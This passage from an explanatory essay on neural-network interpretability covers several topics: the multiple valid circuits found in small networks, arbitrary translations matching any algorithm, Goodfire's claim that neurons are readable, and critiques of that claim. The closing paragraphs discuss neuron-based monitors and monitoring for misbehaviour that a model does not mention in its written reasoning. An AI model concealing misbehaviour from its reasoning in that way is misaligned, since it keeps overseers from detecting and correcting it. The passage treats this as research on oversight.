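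XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can be tested on very few cases. Language models perform far more varied tasks, which may rule out most competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

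### When any algorithm fits any network

The second search also depends on how researchers may translate between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limits on the translation, almost any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network will match it perfectly. Their main assumptions are fairly weak. Different inputs must lead to different internal values, and some internal values must produce each possible output.

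To see why, suppose a layer contains only a different serial number for each applicant. One researcher could write a table that translates each serial number into u and v, and another could write one that translates it into "points for income" and "points for debt". If an intervention changes the points for debt, the second table supplies a serial number that makes the rest of the network give the right score. Both algorithms pass every test because the tables perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. The researchers have moved the complicated part into the translation, just as the bank could earlier make its formula look simple by moving the complicated part into the inputs.

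Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible enough translations, an algorithm for this task scored 100% on interchange interventions in models with random parameters. They could also match the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score, which suggests the complexity of the translation is informative. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

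Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which compute each of the algorithm's variables as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. This restriction rules out lookup tables and makes a perfect score hard to get by accident. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store information in a form that weighted sums can recover.

Even then, more than one algorithm may fit. In the program that uses u and v, income and debt are weighted sums of those two values. To change the first applicant's income from 5 to 3, an engineer sets u to 5 and v to 1, and the program gives 5, as 3a − 2b predicts. So a linear test can't distinguish a program that stores income and debt from one that stores their sum and difference. A stricter rule, that each variable must have its own neurons, would distinguish them.

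Linear translations can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases where a linear translation links features that have no causal connection and makes them behave like the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting translations to rotations, a narrower kind of linear translation, makes false matches less likely, but researchers can then miss real variables in harder tasks.

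The opposite danger is that linear translations are too narrow. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have represented them in clearly non-linear ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had searched mainly with linear tools.

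*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can respond identically to matching interventions without showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate the variables, researchers have to make a further assumption by dividing the network's internal values into non-overlapping blocks and assigning at most one variable to each.

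So looking inside a network can show that an algorithm fits, given assumptions about how the network stores information. Those assumptions need separate evidence, and running the same search on a randomised network is an easy first check.

### Can researchers simply read the neurons?

The strictest assumption, that individual neurons are meaningful, has recently become popular again. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons by mistake. He attributes the evidence for superposition to weak tools and ordinary problems with early networks. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

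Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron started out detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so a strict judge might say it has two jobs.

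The 90% mainly measures readability. Someone can see what a neuron's activations have in common and still be wrong about what the neuron does. But studying neurons does avoid one source of unfaithfulness, because they are parts of the network and not of a second model trained to imitate it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did, and had traced circuits through the neurons.

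Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing faithfulness. In another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and even a vague description might do well at that.

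In their best test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So the description was mostly right about what the neuron contributes when it is highly active, but left out something that affects the output.

In Anthropic's study, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this measure, the "John" neuron does one thing, although it responds to two unrelated subjects. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that most of those neurons represented related concepts.

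This study includes interventions, so it provides evidence about faithfulness as well as readability. But it depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates internal values into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise can corrupt the lens's readings, and they built a version that also filters out spurious words.

None of this makes a large model simulatable. In Goodfire's test, 320 neurons in each layer were still active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, the explanation of a single token would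 get longer as models grew.

Other researchers doubt the broader claim. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, since researchers can know what most neurons respond to but hardly anything about how they work together.

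Readable neurons don't guarantee a unique explanation. When Méloux and colleagues interpreted circuits in one tiny network, they assigned each logic gate to a single neuron and still found about 45,500 interpretations. Goodfire and Anthropic tested descriptions of neurons, but not whether a different account of how the neurons combine would fit equally well.

Many practical uses don't need a unique explanation. A monitor can be useful as long as its warnings are reliable, even if several incompatible explanations would predict the same warnings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. In *Interpretability team priorities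 update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.
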